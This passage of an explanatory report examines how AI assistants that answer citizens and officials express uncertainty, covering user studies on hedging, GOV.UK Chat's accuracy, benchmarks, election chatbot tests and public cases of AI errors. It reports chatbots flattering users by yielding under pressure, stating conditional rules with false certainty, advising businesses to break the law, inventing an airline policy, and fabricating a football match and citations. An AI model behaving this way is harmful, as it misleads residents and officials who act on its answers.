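| Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | At most 0.9% | 24.9% | 0.9% |

The combined instructions told the model to recognise the user's feelings and to hold its position under pressure. The results suggest that an assistant can give in less often and still be kind. But the researchers wrote the instructions to match their own scoring rules, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

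Every model in *FIGS* updated when the user supplied good evidence, even when instructed to put accuracy first. This is more encouraging than the finding that instructions against sycophancy also reduce models' trust in reliable sources. But the tests differ, because facts supplied over several messages give a model more to assess than a single claim attributed to a textbook. The evidence in *FIGS* may also have been too easy to accept.

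### What people think a model knows

People who see only the text of an answer judge its accuracy poorly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o gave to multiple-choice exam questions or trivia questions. Participants read each answer with an explanation and estimated the probability that it was right.

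The models' internal confidence, calculated from probabilities that participants could not see, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, little better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the ordinary explanations left out.

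The researchers then varied the stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and the length of the explanation. For GPT-3.5, the typical long version had 115 words, the short one 34, and the one without reasons 9. Each step up in stated confidence or length made participants more confident. But longer explanations did not help people spot errors. AUROC was 0.54 for the long versions and 0.57 for those without reasons. An office that asks an assistant to explain every answer in full may make residents trust the answers more without helping them spot the wrong ones.

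Steyvers and colleagues also estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. They kept only the cases in which a participant had, by chance, seen matching wording. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. A statement of doubt helps only if the reader can get a better answer elsewhere, so one about the invented allowance should include the benefits office's telephone number.

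### Whether hedging makes people ignore good answers

Stated doubt may also make people less likely to accept correct answers. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial that can test this. The researchers gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI help, and the others saw answers based on replies from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of them wrong. In two of these groups, half the answers began with doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the doubt gave no clue to which ones were wrong.

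First-person doubt lowered agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised people's accuracy from 64% to 73%. General doubt had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. The group without AI was 74% accurate, about the same as the best AI group. This is unsurprising, since the AI was wrong half the time and 93% of the group without it searched the internet.

The next table shows how often people in the two hedged groups gave the right answer, depending on whether the AI was right.

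| Wording | AI right: without doubt → with doubt | AI wrong: without doubt → with doubt |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 92% → 89% | 44% → 52% |
| General | 95% → 83% | 33% → 48% |

The objection is partly correct. Stated doubt lowered people's accuracy by 3 points in the first-person group and 12 in the general group when the AI was right, and raised it by 8 and 15 points when the AI was wrong. The net effect was positive in this trial because half the AI's answers were wrong. Based on the first-person figures, hedging at random would lower people's overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time.

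Suppose an assistant gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If it hedged all 100, people would make about 2.7 fewer correct decisions on the right answers and only 0.8 more on the wrong ones. If it hedged just ten answers, six of them wrong, the loss would be 0.1 and the gain 0.5. Hedging therefore helps only if the assistant hedges wrong answers more often than right ones. Even then the benefit is small, because nearly half the participants still gave the wrong answer after reading a hedged version of it. These calculations use exploratory results from a small set of questions, so the exact point at which hedging starts to help is uncertain.

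Frequent hedging may also discourage people from using a system. Participants' willingness to use the system, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.25 to 2.91 when it expressed doubt in the first person. Kim and colleagues note that this would be a drawback where people already trust a system too little.

### Numbers, phrases and highlighted passages

Small differences in phrasing can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared answers introduced by different phrases. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 16% after a guess that mentioned "some uncertainty", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the published shares are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so chance may explain part of the gap between "pretty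 sure" and "pretty confident". Still, "I'm not sure, maybe" has almost the same effect as refusing to answer, so an assistant should not attach it to an answer that is 70% likely to be right.

More detail about doubt does not necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no measure of doubt. The other groups each saw one of three formats: a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on uncertain words.

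Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often, possibly because the unhighlighted text looked as if someone had checked it. The single score and the diagram did not increase agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. The diagram also made people less likely to search the internet or open the links. None of the three reliably improved accuracy, though the groups, at about 48 people each, may have been too small to show a moderate gain.

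| Way to show doubt | Effect on readers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Number for the whole answer | Less confidence in their own answer; no reliable gain in accuracy | Does not show which part is doubtful |
| First-person phrase | Less agreement and higher accuracy in the trial by Kim and colleagues | Similar phrases can have very different effects |
| Scores for reasoning steps | Less checking of outside sources | The diagram replaces independent checks |
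| Highlighted words | More agreement with the AI | Text without highlighting may look verified |

These trials used different questions, models and displays, so they do not show which format is best. In its design guidance, Microsoft suggests first-person wording with or without a number, such as "I am 60% confident that...", but warns that this can backfire and advises testing it with the system's users. *U-Lens* (2026) cites studies in which stated doubt changed people's trust, reliance and decisions, and treats finding, judging and acting on doubt as separate tasks for the reader.

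For the invented allowance, plain words can support all three tasks: "I'm not sure whether hospital days count, and this decides whether you keep the allowance. Please ask the benefits office before you rely on the money." The doubt should come early, as it did in the trials of phrases, because a confident opening can mislead even when a later line corrects it. The next section describes a real answer about a heating payment that had this fault.

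An office can test how it words doubt by giving volunteers a mix of right and wrong answers, showing or hiding the doubt at random, and recording what they decide and whether they check. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point gain in the first-person group, the test would need about 550 independent judgements of wrong answers with the doubt shown and another 550 with it hidden.

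## Systems that answer citizens

The UK government offers an AI assistant called GOV.UK Chat to all users of its mobile app. Like America.gov, it answers from official pages. The Government Digital Service, which builds it, has published how it works and how often its answers are accurate.

### How GOV.UK Chat works

Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a retrieval system that runs on Anthropic's models. It has five main parts:

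- **Filtering.** Software uses labels on each GOV.UK page to favour authoritative and current guidance, and removes anything with personal information. It splits pages into sections and keeps the headings with them, so that a rule for people under 18, for example, stays under its heading.
- **Retrieval.** The search compares the meaning of a question with the meaning of each section, so "money for heating" can find a page on the winter fuel payment. It then adjusts the ranking by type of document.
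- **Routing.** A language model decides whether a message is a greeting, a request for advice, a question that GOV.UK can answer or something else, and picks a matching kind of response.
- **Generation.** The model receives the retrieved sections, with instructions to answer only from them and to cite them. If they cover only part of the question, it gives a partial answer and directs the user to the closest guidance.
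- **Checks.** One check blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes anything, and another examines the finished answer.

The team judges each change to the system by six criteria:

1. **Groundedness:** answers keep strictly to the retrieved content.
2. **Relevance and answer rate:** answers address the question, and the system handles questions outside its scope correctly.
3. **Factual accuracy:** every fact agrees with GOV.UK.
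4. **Factual completeness:** answers include all the necessary details.
5. **Reliability:** performance and answers are consistent.
6. **Reputational safety:** the system limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content.

An answer can be fully grounded in the retrieved text and still mislead. If the search found the 28-day limit for the invented heating allowance but missed a separate section that exempts hospital stays, the model could state the limit without the exception. Testing against the completeness criterion would catch this omission, but a resident would see no sign of it in the answer. None of the six criteria covers whether answers express more doubt when they are more likely to be wrong.

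### What the pilots measured

The Government Digital Service team ran two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks. According to the team's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, thanks to the team's work and better models.

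Experts and automated tools mark the answers, and they count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published GOV.UK content. Many of the "inaccurate" answers addressed only part of the question. The share of answers that contain a false statement is therefore probably below 10%, but the team does not report that figure.

During the website pilot, some people got no answer because of how they phrased their questions. The team then let the system ask a clarifying question when a message is ambiguous. The system now answers 88% of the questions within its scope.

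In a follow-up survey, 73% of app users found the system useful and 64% were satisfied. The study analysed only 45 responses, so these figures could easily be off by 7 points or more. They are also weak evidence of accuracy, because people judge an answer's accuracy poorly when they see only its text.

Accuracy and answer rate do not measure calibration. Suppose people ask 1,000 questions within the system's scope. At the published rates, it answers 880 of them, 792 accurately and 88 inaccurately. The table compares two invented systems that both produce these results. A "specific warning" is a statement of doubt about a particular answer.

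| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers with a specific warning | 79 of 792 | 79 of 792 |
| Inaccurate answers with a specific warning | 66 of 88 | 9 of 88 |
| Share inaccurate among answers with a warning | 46% | 10% |
| Share inaccurate among answers without one | 3% | 10% |

A user of System A who checks only the answers with a warning will find three-quarters of the errors. System B's warnings are useless, because its answers are equally likely to be wrong with or without a warning. Both systems would have the same reported accuracy (90%) and answer rate (88%).

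The accuracy score may penalise good calibration. If an answer covers half of a question and clearly states which half it leaves out, a marker could still count it as inaccurate for being incomplete.

The Government Digital Service's posts of March, May and August 2026 include no calibration result, and their latest accuracy figure is 90%. The team could measure calibration with little extra work, because it already has marked answers. Its markers would only need to record whether each answer expressed doubt, and about what.

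GOV.UK Chat gives users a general warning. Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes three introductory screens, one of which tells people that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check the sources. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official user guidance, also warns that AI tools can "confidently provide false information". Every answer links to the pages behind it, so users can check it more easily. But like any standing disclaimer, the warning does not show which answers need checking.

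### Two misleading answers about tax

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a UK organisation that explains tax to people on low incomes, put common tax questions to GOV.UK Chat in May 2026. In *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), LITRG praised the chatbot's reply to a question about whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filing a tax return. The chatbot gave the correct threshold of £10,000 and added that other circumstances could still require a return.

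LITRG also asked whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister, and the chatbot wrongly replied that none would be. UK tax rules generally treat a gift as a sale at market value. An owner who bought a house for £150,000 and gave it away when it was worth £250,000 would be treated as having gained £100,000, despite receiving no money. Tax might still not be due, for example if the house had always been the owner's main home. A good answer would have explained the market-value rule and asked how the owner had used the house.

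The third answer, mentioned in the previous section, was about repaying the heating payment. LITRG told the chatbot "My pension is £33,000" and asked whether the payment had to be repaid. The reply began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." This is correct if the pension is the person's only income, but repayment depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000. Another £2,500 from part-time work would bring the total to £35,500, and the person would have to repay. "My pension" could also mean a private pension, with the taxable State Pension on top.

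The chatbot then suggested checking whether the person's income was over the threshold and linked to the right guidance. LITRG is concerned that people may stop reading after the first line. The reply could put the condition first, as in this invented example: "You have to repay it only if your total taxable income is over £35,000. Your £33,000 pension is below that, but you need to add any other income."

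The chatbot could also have asked about other income. Under the assumptions in the section on ambiguity, a clarifying question is worth six minutes of someone's time if the chance of a misunderstanding is above 1.4%. The chance that a pensioner has another £2,000 of income is surely higher. However, the team added clarifying questions for ambiguous messages, and this message is clearly worded but leaves out a fact that the rule depends on. That may be harder for a system to detect.

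LITRG's test shows what kinds of error occur, but not how common they are. LITRG found accuracy below the official 90%, but it gives no score and notes that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. Chance greatly affects the results of small tests, so a system that is right 90% of the time would still get two or more answers wrong in about a quarter of ten-question tests.

### CitizenQuery-UK

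A much larger test covers general-purpose models that answer without searching GOV.UK. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, built it in four steps:

1. They collected 2,781 GOV.UK pages on subjects such as benefits, tax and childcare.
2. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, write questions and expected answers from each page. The questions imitate the style of posts on public forums and come from invented people of different ages, incomes and levels of education. This produced 22,066 pairs.
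3. Eleven models answered a selection of the questions. Seven received 7,355 questions, and four OpenAI models received 500.
4. A small program set aside replies that it classified as abstentions. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, split the other replies into separate claims and checked each against the expected answer.

If a reply makes C claims, of which the expected answer supports S, and the expected answer contains K facts, then

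precision P = S/C

recall R = S/K, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2PR/(P + R)

For example, a reply might make 20 claims, 16 of them supported, when the expected answer has 10 facts. Its precision is then 0.8 and its recall is 1, which gives a score of 1.6/1.8 = 0.89.

The table shows six of the models, tested without example answers in the prompt.

| Model | Average score | Median score | Standard deviation | Abstentions | Extra claims per reply |
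|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.38% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.16% | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.80% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.20% | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.37% | 5.7 |

The variation in each model's scores is more worrying than the differences between models. At least half of ChatGPT 5.2's replies scored 0.96 or more, but enough scored very low to lower its average to 0.81. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* gives examples of such failures. Llama 3.1 8B produced the false claim that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, which could lead a parent to pay for an unnecessary legal process. Another model gave a false condition for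 Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people who bring up a child whose parents have died.

The models almost never abstained. The program that detects abstentions wrongly flags about 0.67% of ordinary answers, so only Kimi's abstention rate was clearly higher than these errors could explain. Every question had an answer on GOV.UK, so a low rate is not in itself a fault. But the models did not know all the answers, and the results do not show how often they declined questions they would have got wrong.

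The program's definition of abstention does not suit this purpose well. It includes replies that present two opposing perspectives, reject a mistaken assumption in the question or admit a gap in knowledge. The good answer about the invented allowance, which set out both the 28-day and the 42-day limit, could therefore count as an abstention and receive no score, while a reply with a stock disclaimer would be treated as an ordinary answer.

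Another weakness is that recall counts supported claims without checking which facts they cover, so a long reply can repeat a few facts, leave out an important one and still get full marks. Claude Haiku's result suggests that something like this happened. If a typical expected answer had ten facts, Claude's replies would have averaged about 27 claims, and those ten facts would have to support roughly 21 of them to give an average score of 0.87. Either the replies repeated themselves or the small judging model marked too many claims as supported.

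True statements that go beyond the expected answer can also lower a score. A language model wrote the expected answers, and three people checked a sample of 100 pairs. Some of these answers will become wrong as rules change. The results give an office good reason not to rely on a model's memory, but they do not predict how well a system such as GOV.UK Chat will work when given the right pages.

### Election questions

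Election rules are a hard test even for systems that search the web, because they differ between US states and can change shortly before a vote. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 responses from six chatbots with web search in June 2026 for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, an Institute for Strategic Dialogue report. Each chatbot answered 20 questions about each of ten states, in both English and Spanish. Fifteen were ordinary questions from voters, and five were leading questions based on false or misleading claims.

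The researchers wrote complete answers from official sources, then graded each reply to an ordinary question:

- **Accurate:** current, specific and complete.
- **Incomplete:** right at its core, but a voter who followed it could miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.
- **Outdated:** based on an earlier election or a law that has since changed.
- **Inaccurate:** in conflict with the official sources, including replies that invented a requirement or presented a conditional result as automatic.

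In English, 71% of replies were accurate, 16% were incomplete and 12% were outdated or inaccurate. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate at 89%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash at 84%. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%. In Spanish, 55% of replies were accurate and 18% were outdated or inaccurate. Most of the difference between the languages came from missing details, so Spanish-speaking voters were more likely to get a correct answer that left out an important deadline or exception.

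De la Fuente and colleagues describe a recurring pattern of "false certainty", in which models gave definite answers about rules that were conditional or had recently changed. Arizona election officials contact voters whose mail-ballot signatures they cannot verify. Five of the six models said that these voters had five business days after the election to fix the problem, but the limit for 2026 was five calendar days. For an election on Tuesday 3 November, a voter who relied on that answer could have been two days late. On a Pennsylvania question, all six models gave an outdated answer in at least one language, so agreement among chatbots did not show that an answer was right.

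The models sometimes left out information that they gave when asked about it directly. Utah asks voters to write four digits from an identity document on their mail ballots, but a ballot without them can still count if the signature matches. When the question was specifically about this rule, 10 of 12 replies mentioned the signature. Of 36 replies to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained that a matching signature could replace them.

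Whether a reply cited a source helped to separate good answers from bad ones. Only a third of the replies that cited no source were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. An office could hold back any reply without a source. The type of source helped less. Government pages made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and 38% of Gemini's, yet both systems did well.

The chatbots refuted 91% of the leading claims in English and affirmed 1%. Each conversation had a single question, so this does not show how they would respond to a persistent user. The overall results may be worse than they would be for a typical state, because the researchers chose states with recent changes or disputes. They asked each question once, and reached five of the six models through APIs instead of the public apps. They did not report how many of the wrong answers came with a warning, so "false certainty" describes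 the replies but was not measured.

Other studies from 2026 report very different error rates, largely because they define errors differently. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) checked factual claims in answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. Their error rates fell from 8.2% and 6.9% in autumn 2025 to zero in early 2026. ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, but the study did not count this as an error. During the study, Google also stopped writing summaries for many election questions and gave only links, which contain few claims that could be wrong.

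*Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a Forum AI study that found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of chatbot answers about elections. When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% of the answers failed.

The Washington Post reviewed 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, summarises the results as "A nearly 48-percent error rate", which is the share of cases in which the chatbot did not find the congressional district for an exact address. When it did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time. Of every 100 attempts, about 41 gave the right district, 11 gave a wrong one and 48 gave none. Failing to name a district is a serious failure of service, but the voter knows to look elsewhere. A voter given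 the wrong district may prepare to vote in the wrong race. Some guides had similarly misleading errors, such as one for Missouri that included a Senate seat that was not up for election.

| Study | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| De la Fuente and colleagues, English | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, English | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% |
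| States United, early 2026 | A factual claim that official sources contradict | 0% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error | 36% |
| Forum AI | A fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| Washington Post voter guides | Wrong district, when the chatbot named one | 22% |

The questions and models also differed, so readers cannot use the table to rank the chatbots. A public body that reads "90% accurate" in a vendor's offer should ask which of these definitions the vendor used.

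### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. A press release promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages" (The City, 2024). According to Vice, when journalists from The City and The Markup tested the chatbot in 2024, it advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with federal housing vouchers and told business owners they could take a share of their workers' tips.

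Days later, Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* that the city had kept the chatbot online. Its page now told users to double-check every answer and not to treat the responses as "legal or professional advice". This left business owners to check the answers, though many would have used the chatbot because they did not know the rules. The chatbot is of little use to owners if they have to read the official page anyway, but they may break the law if they trust it without checking.

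Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, inherited the chatbot from the administration that launched it. TechRadar reports that he called it "functionally unusable" and announced its removal as the city looked for savings. The Markup (2026) put the cost of building its foundations at nearly $600,000. At the end of January, the city had not set a date for taking it down.

### Who bears the cost of a wrong answer

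In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ruled that a company cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its chatbot. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes how Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline had no such policy. When Moffatt claimed the money, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay.

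The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal did not expect Moffatt to check one part of the airline's website against another. This reasoning weakens the defence that a user could have followed a link, though another court might decide differently if there were a prominent warning.

The ruling is less helpful to someone who relies on a government chatbot. It does not bind other courts and concerned a company's dealings with a customer. Legislation generally fixes how much tax a person owes or which benefits they can receive, whatever an assistant has told them. LITRG reminds users of GOV.UK Chat that they remain responsible for following tax rules, and advises them to screenshot its answers. A screenshot could help someone argue against a penalty but would not normally cancel the tax. The person who gave a house to a sister might therefore still owe tax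 on the gain, with no money from a sale to pay it.

Lost money is sometimes easier to restore than a missed deadline. If an assistant gives a resident the wrong email address for appeals about the invented allowance, and the appeal arrives too late, correcting the address afterwards does not help the resident unless someone with the power to extend the deadline agrees to do so. An office can reduce this risk by having software copy addresses, telephone numbers and deadlines from a list that staff maintain, so that the model never writes them.

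An office that loses less from errors than residents do also has a reason to let its assistant answer too often. Suppose a right answer saves both the resident and the office an hour, while a wrong one loses the resident six hours and the office only one. By the threshold formula for declining, the resident would want an answer only if it was at least 86% likely to be right, but the office would benefit from any answer more than 50% likely to be right. A promise to waive penalties for people who relied on a saved answer would shift some of their losses to the office and bring the two thresholds closer.

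## AI advice to officials

When an official asks a model for help with a briefing, most of the people who act on the answer never see the exchange. The official copies a sentence into a document, a manager shortens it, and a minister or committee reads the result under the department's name. By contrast, a person who asks GOV.UK Chat a question sees the whole answer, including its links and any warning.

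Doubt can disappear at each step between a model's answer and a public announcement. Suppose a policy officer asks about the invented heating allowance, and the model replies that one page gives a limit of 42 days and another gives 28. The officer writes "the limit appears to be 42 days" in a draft briefing. A manager deletes "appears to be" to save space, and the minister announces a limit of 42 days. The model reported the conflict clearly, but the minister saw neither its reply nor the general warning about mistakes in the chat window, and so had no reason to question the figure. Anyone who later finds the figure in both the briefing and the announcement may mistake them for two independent sources.

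### How an invented football match reached a safety committee

The Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv played Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025 without its fans. The city's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the council on safety at events, had excluded them on the recommendation of West Midlands Police. A police report to the group listed Maccabi's most recent UK match as a game against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, which never took place.

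*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) quotes a police interviewee who called the match "an AI hallucination" from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, examined the case for the home secretary. The Home Affairs Committee, a committee of MPs, held its own inquiry. The timeline draws on Cooke's letter and the committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

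| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | A West Midlands officer talks to Dutch police by video about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam |
| 10 October | A police commander sends the group's chair a letter about Amsterdam, with some claims from an AI search |
| 16 October | The group decides to exclude away fans |
| 24 October | The group meets again, with a written police report that includes the invented match |
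| 1 December | Chief Constable Craig Guildford tells MPs that the match came from "social media scraping", not AI |
| 6 January 2026 | Guildford tells MPs that the force does not use AI and that the match came from a Google search |
| 12 January | Guildford corrects this in writing and names Copilot as the source |

The group decided on the original ban eight days before it received the report, so the invented match did not cause that decision. The match could only have helped keep the ban in place, since the chair wanted the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue".

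Other output from Copilot may have mattered more. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and the letter of 10 October reached the chair before the decision. The committee does not say which sentences came from Copilot. Cooke says the police's spoken briefing on 16 October did not repeat the letter's errors. AI may therefore have influenced the ban, but nobody has shown how much.

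At least eight checks failed:

| Check | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Permission to use the tool | Someone apparently used Copilot without authorisation and did not tell senior officers at first |
| Looking up the claim | Nobody confirmed the match, though a list of past fixtures would have settled the matter |
| Intelligence unit | Some material bypassed it, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in the report |
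| Senior approval | The top level of the force apparently approved the report with its errors |
| Records | The officer who spoke to Dutch police threw away the handwritten notes, so nobody could compare the claims with them |
| Outside challenge | The advisory group accepted the police account, although the events in Amsterdam were on the public record |
| Elected oversight | The police and crime commissioner accepted the chief constable's assurances, while quoting a Dutch report that contradicted the force |
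| Answers to Parliament | People in the force knew about Copilot by 6 January, but nobody told Guildford before he gave evidence |

The committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, but criticised a "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", because MPs had asked about AI five weeks earlier. Guildford stepped down in January, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026). In August, the police watchdog, the IOPC, said it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member.

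### What was wrong apart from the match

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October, including the West Ham match. Most of the others distort real events. According to the report, Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river, but Dutch police described others throwing one Maccabi supporter into a canal. The report also stated that 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a different match, in Paris. Guildford later called the 5,000 a "professional assumption".

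Cooke attributes the imbalance in the police's evidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing view. The force consulted police in the Netherlands but not in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. In a statement to MPs reproduced by Westminster Brief, the home secretary named Greece, Ukraine and Denmark, and said the more recent matches there had been more peaceful. The force consulted local Jewish representatives only after recommending the ban. According to the Home Affairs Committee, it played down threats to the visiting fans from people in Birmingham.

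Removing the invented match would have left all of these faults in place. Even a ban on AI would not have made the force consult more widely. But the two problems probably made each other worse, since people are less likely to check a false claim that fits what they already believe. The case also does not prove that admitting the fans would have been safe, as Cooke accepts that the police correctly recognised a high-risk match.

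The evidence about the Copilot query is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Copilot's answer included any warning that it might be wrong. Such a warning would have helped the advisory group only if the officer had copied it into the report. The report's errors also spread beyond the group. One officer told inspectors that the force had drawn its main media messages from the report.

### Invented references in government papers

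Invented references are easier to find than other errors because anyone can check whether a source exists. The consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's employment department about the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, found fabricated references and a misquoted court judgment in it, according to SightsIn Plus' *Deloitte to refund Australian government over AI errors* (2025). The Australian Financial Review published the story in August 2025.

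In a letter to the finance department, Deloitte (2025) explained that staff had used AI at the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. They had given the AI tools the full list of sources. Using AI for clerical tasks can therefore introduce fabrications into research that people did themselves. Deloitte said that staff had reviewed the AI output and missed some errors. Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) admitted in an apology to the employment department that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

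Deloitte refunded A$97,587, or 22%, of the A$440,000 contract, according to finance department testimony reported in the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a corrected report in October 2025 and replaced it with another in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

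South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026. The cabinet had already approved it, according to the African News Agency's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources* (2026). The news outlet News24 then found that the draft cited several academic journals that did not exist, ITWeb (2026) reports. At least 10% of the academic references were fictitious, according to DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026). The government withdrew the draft after 16 days. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that staff had included AI-generated citations "without proper verification", according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026).

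In the United States, the health department cited seven articles in new rules for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Two appeared to be entirely made up and three were not in the journals named, according to a judge's opinion described in Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026). The judge called such errors "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", which is an inference rather than proof that staff used AI. *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) blocked the policy until a final ruling, partly because the judge also found that the department had not given enough evidence for the policy itself.

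In all three cases, people outside the responsible department exposed the errors. A simple check before publication would probably have caught them. If 10% of a paper's references are fictitious, a clerk who looks up 20 at random has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one. If five of seven references are bad, looking up two at random gives a 95% chance of finding a problem. But looking up a reference shows only whether the source exists. The judge also criticised citations of studies that did not support the department's claims, and someone has to read the studies to find those errors.

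### A standard for human analysts

The federal purchasing rules for AI call for models to acknowledge uncertainty but do not prescribe wording. US intelligence analysts have a more detailed standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203. It is set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. The directive dates from 2007 and followed a law that Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks and a flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. The National Intelligence University says the estimate contained "unexplained confidence language".

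The directive separates two kinds of uncertainty. Likelihood is the probability that an event will happen, and analysts must express it in one of two fixed sets of terms:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
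| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

In the directive, confidence describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. The same analyst might also give each candidate in a foreign election an even chance, but with low confidence because there are no opinion polls. One good poll could change the election estimate a lot, while more information about the coin would change nothing. AI researchers use the word differently, and a model's "80% sure" usually refers to likelihood, not the strength of the evidence.

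Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse them. They must also describe their sources, separate information from assumptions and judgements, consider alternative explanations, and name developments that would change their view. They must put the main message first and must not let a preference for a policy influence it.

The following briefing about the allowance, supposedly written by a model, breaks most of these rules. The briefing and all its figures are invented.

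> We have high confidence that raising the absence limit from 28 to 42 days is likely to halve the number of residents who lose the winter allowance. A neighbouring region saw the same result. The ministry should make the change.

A version that follows the directive might read:

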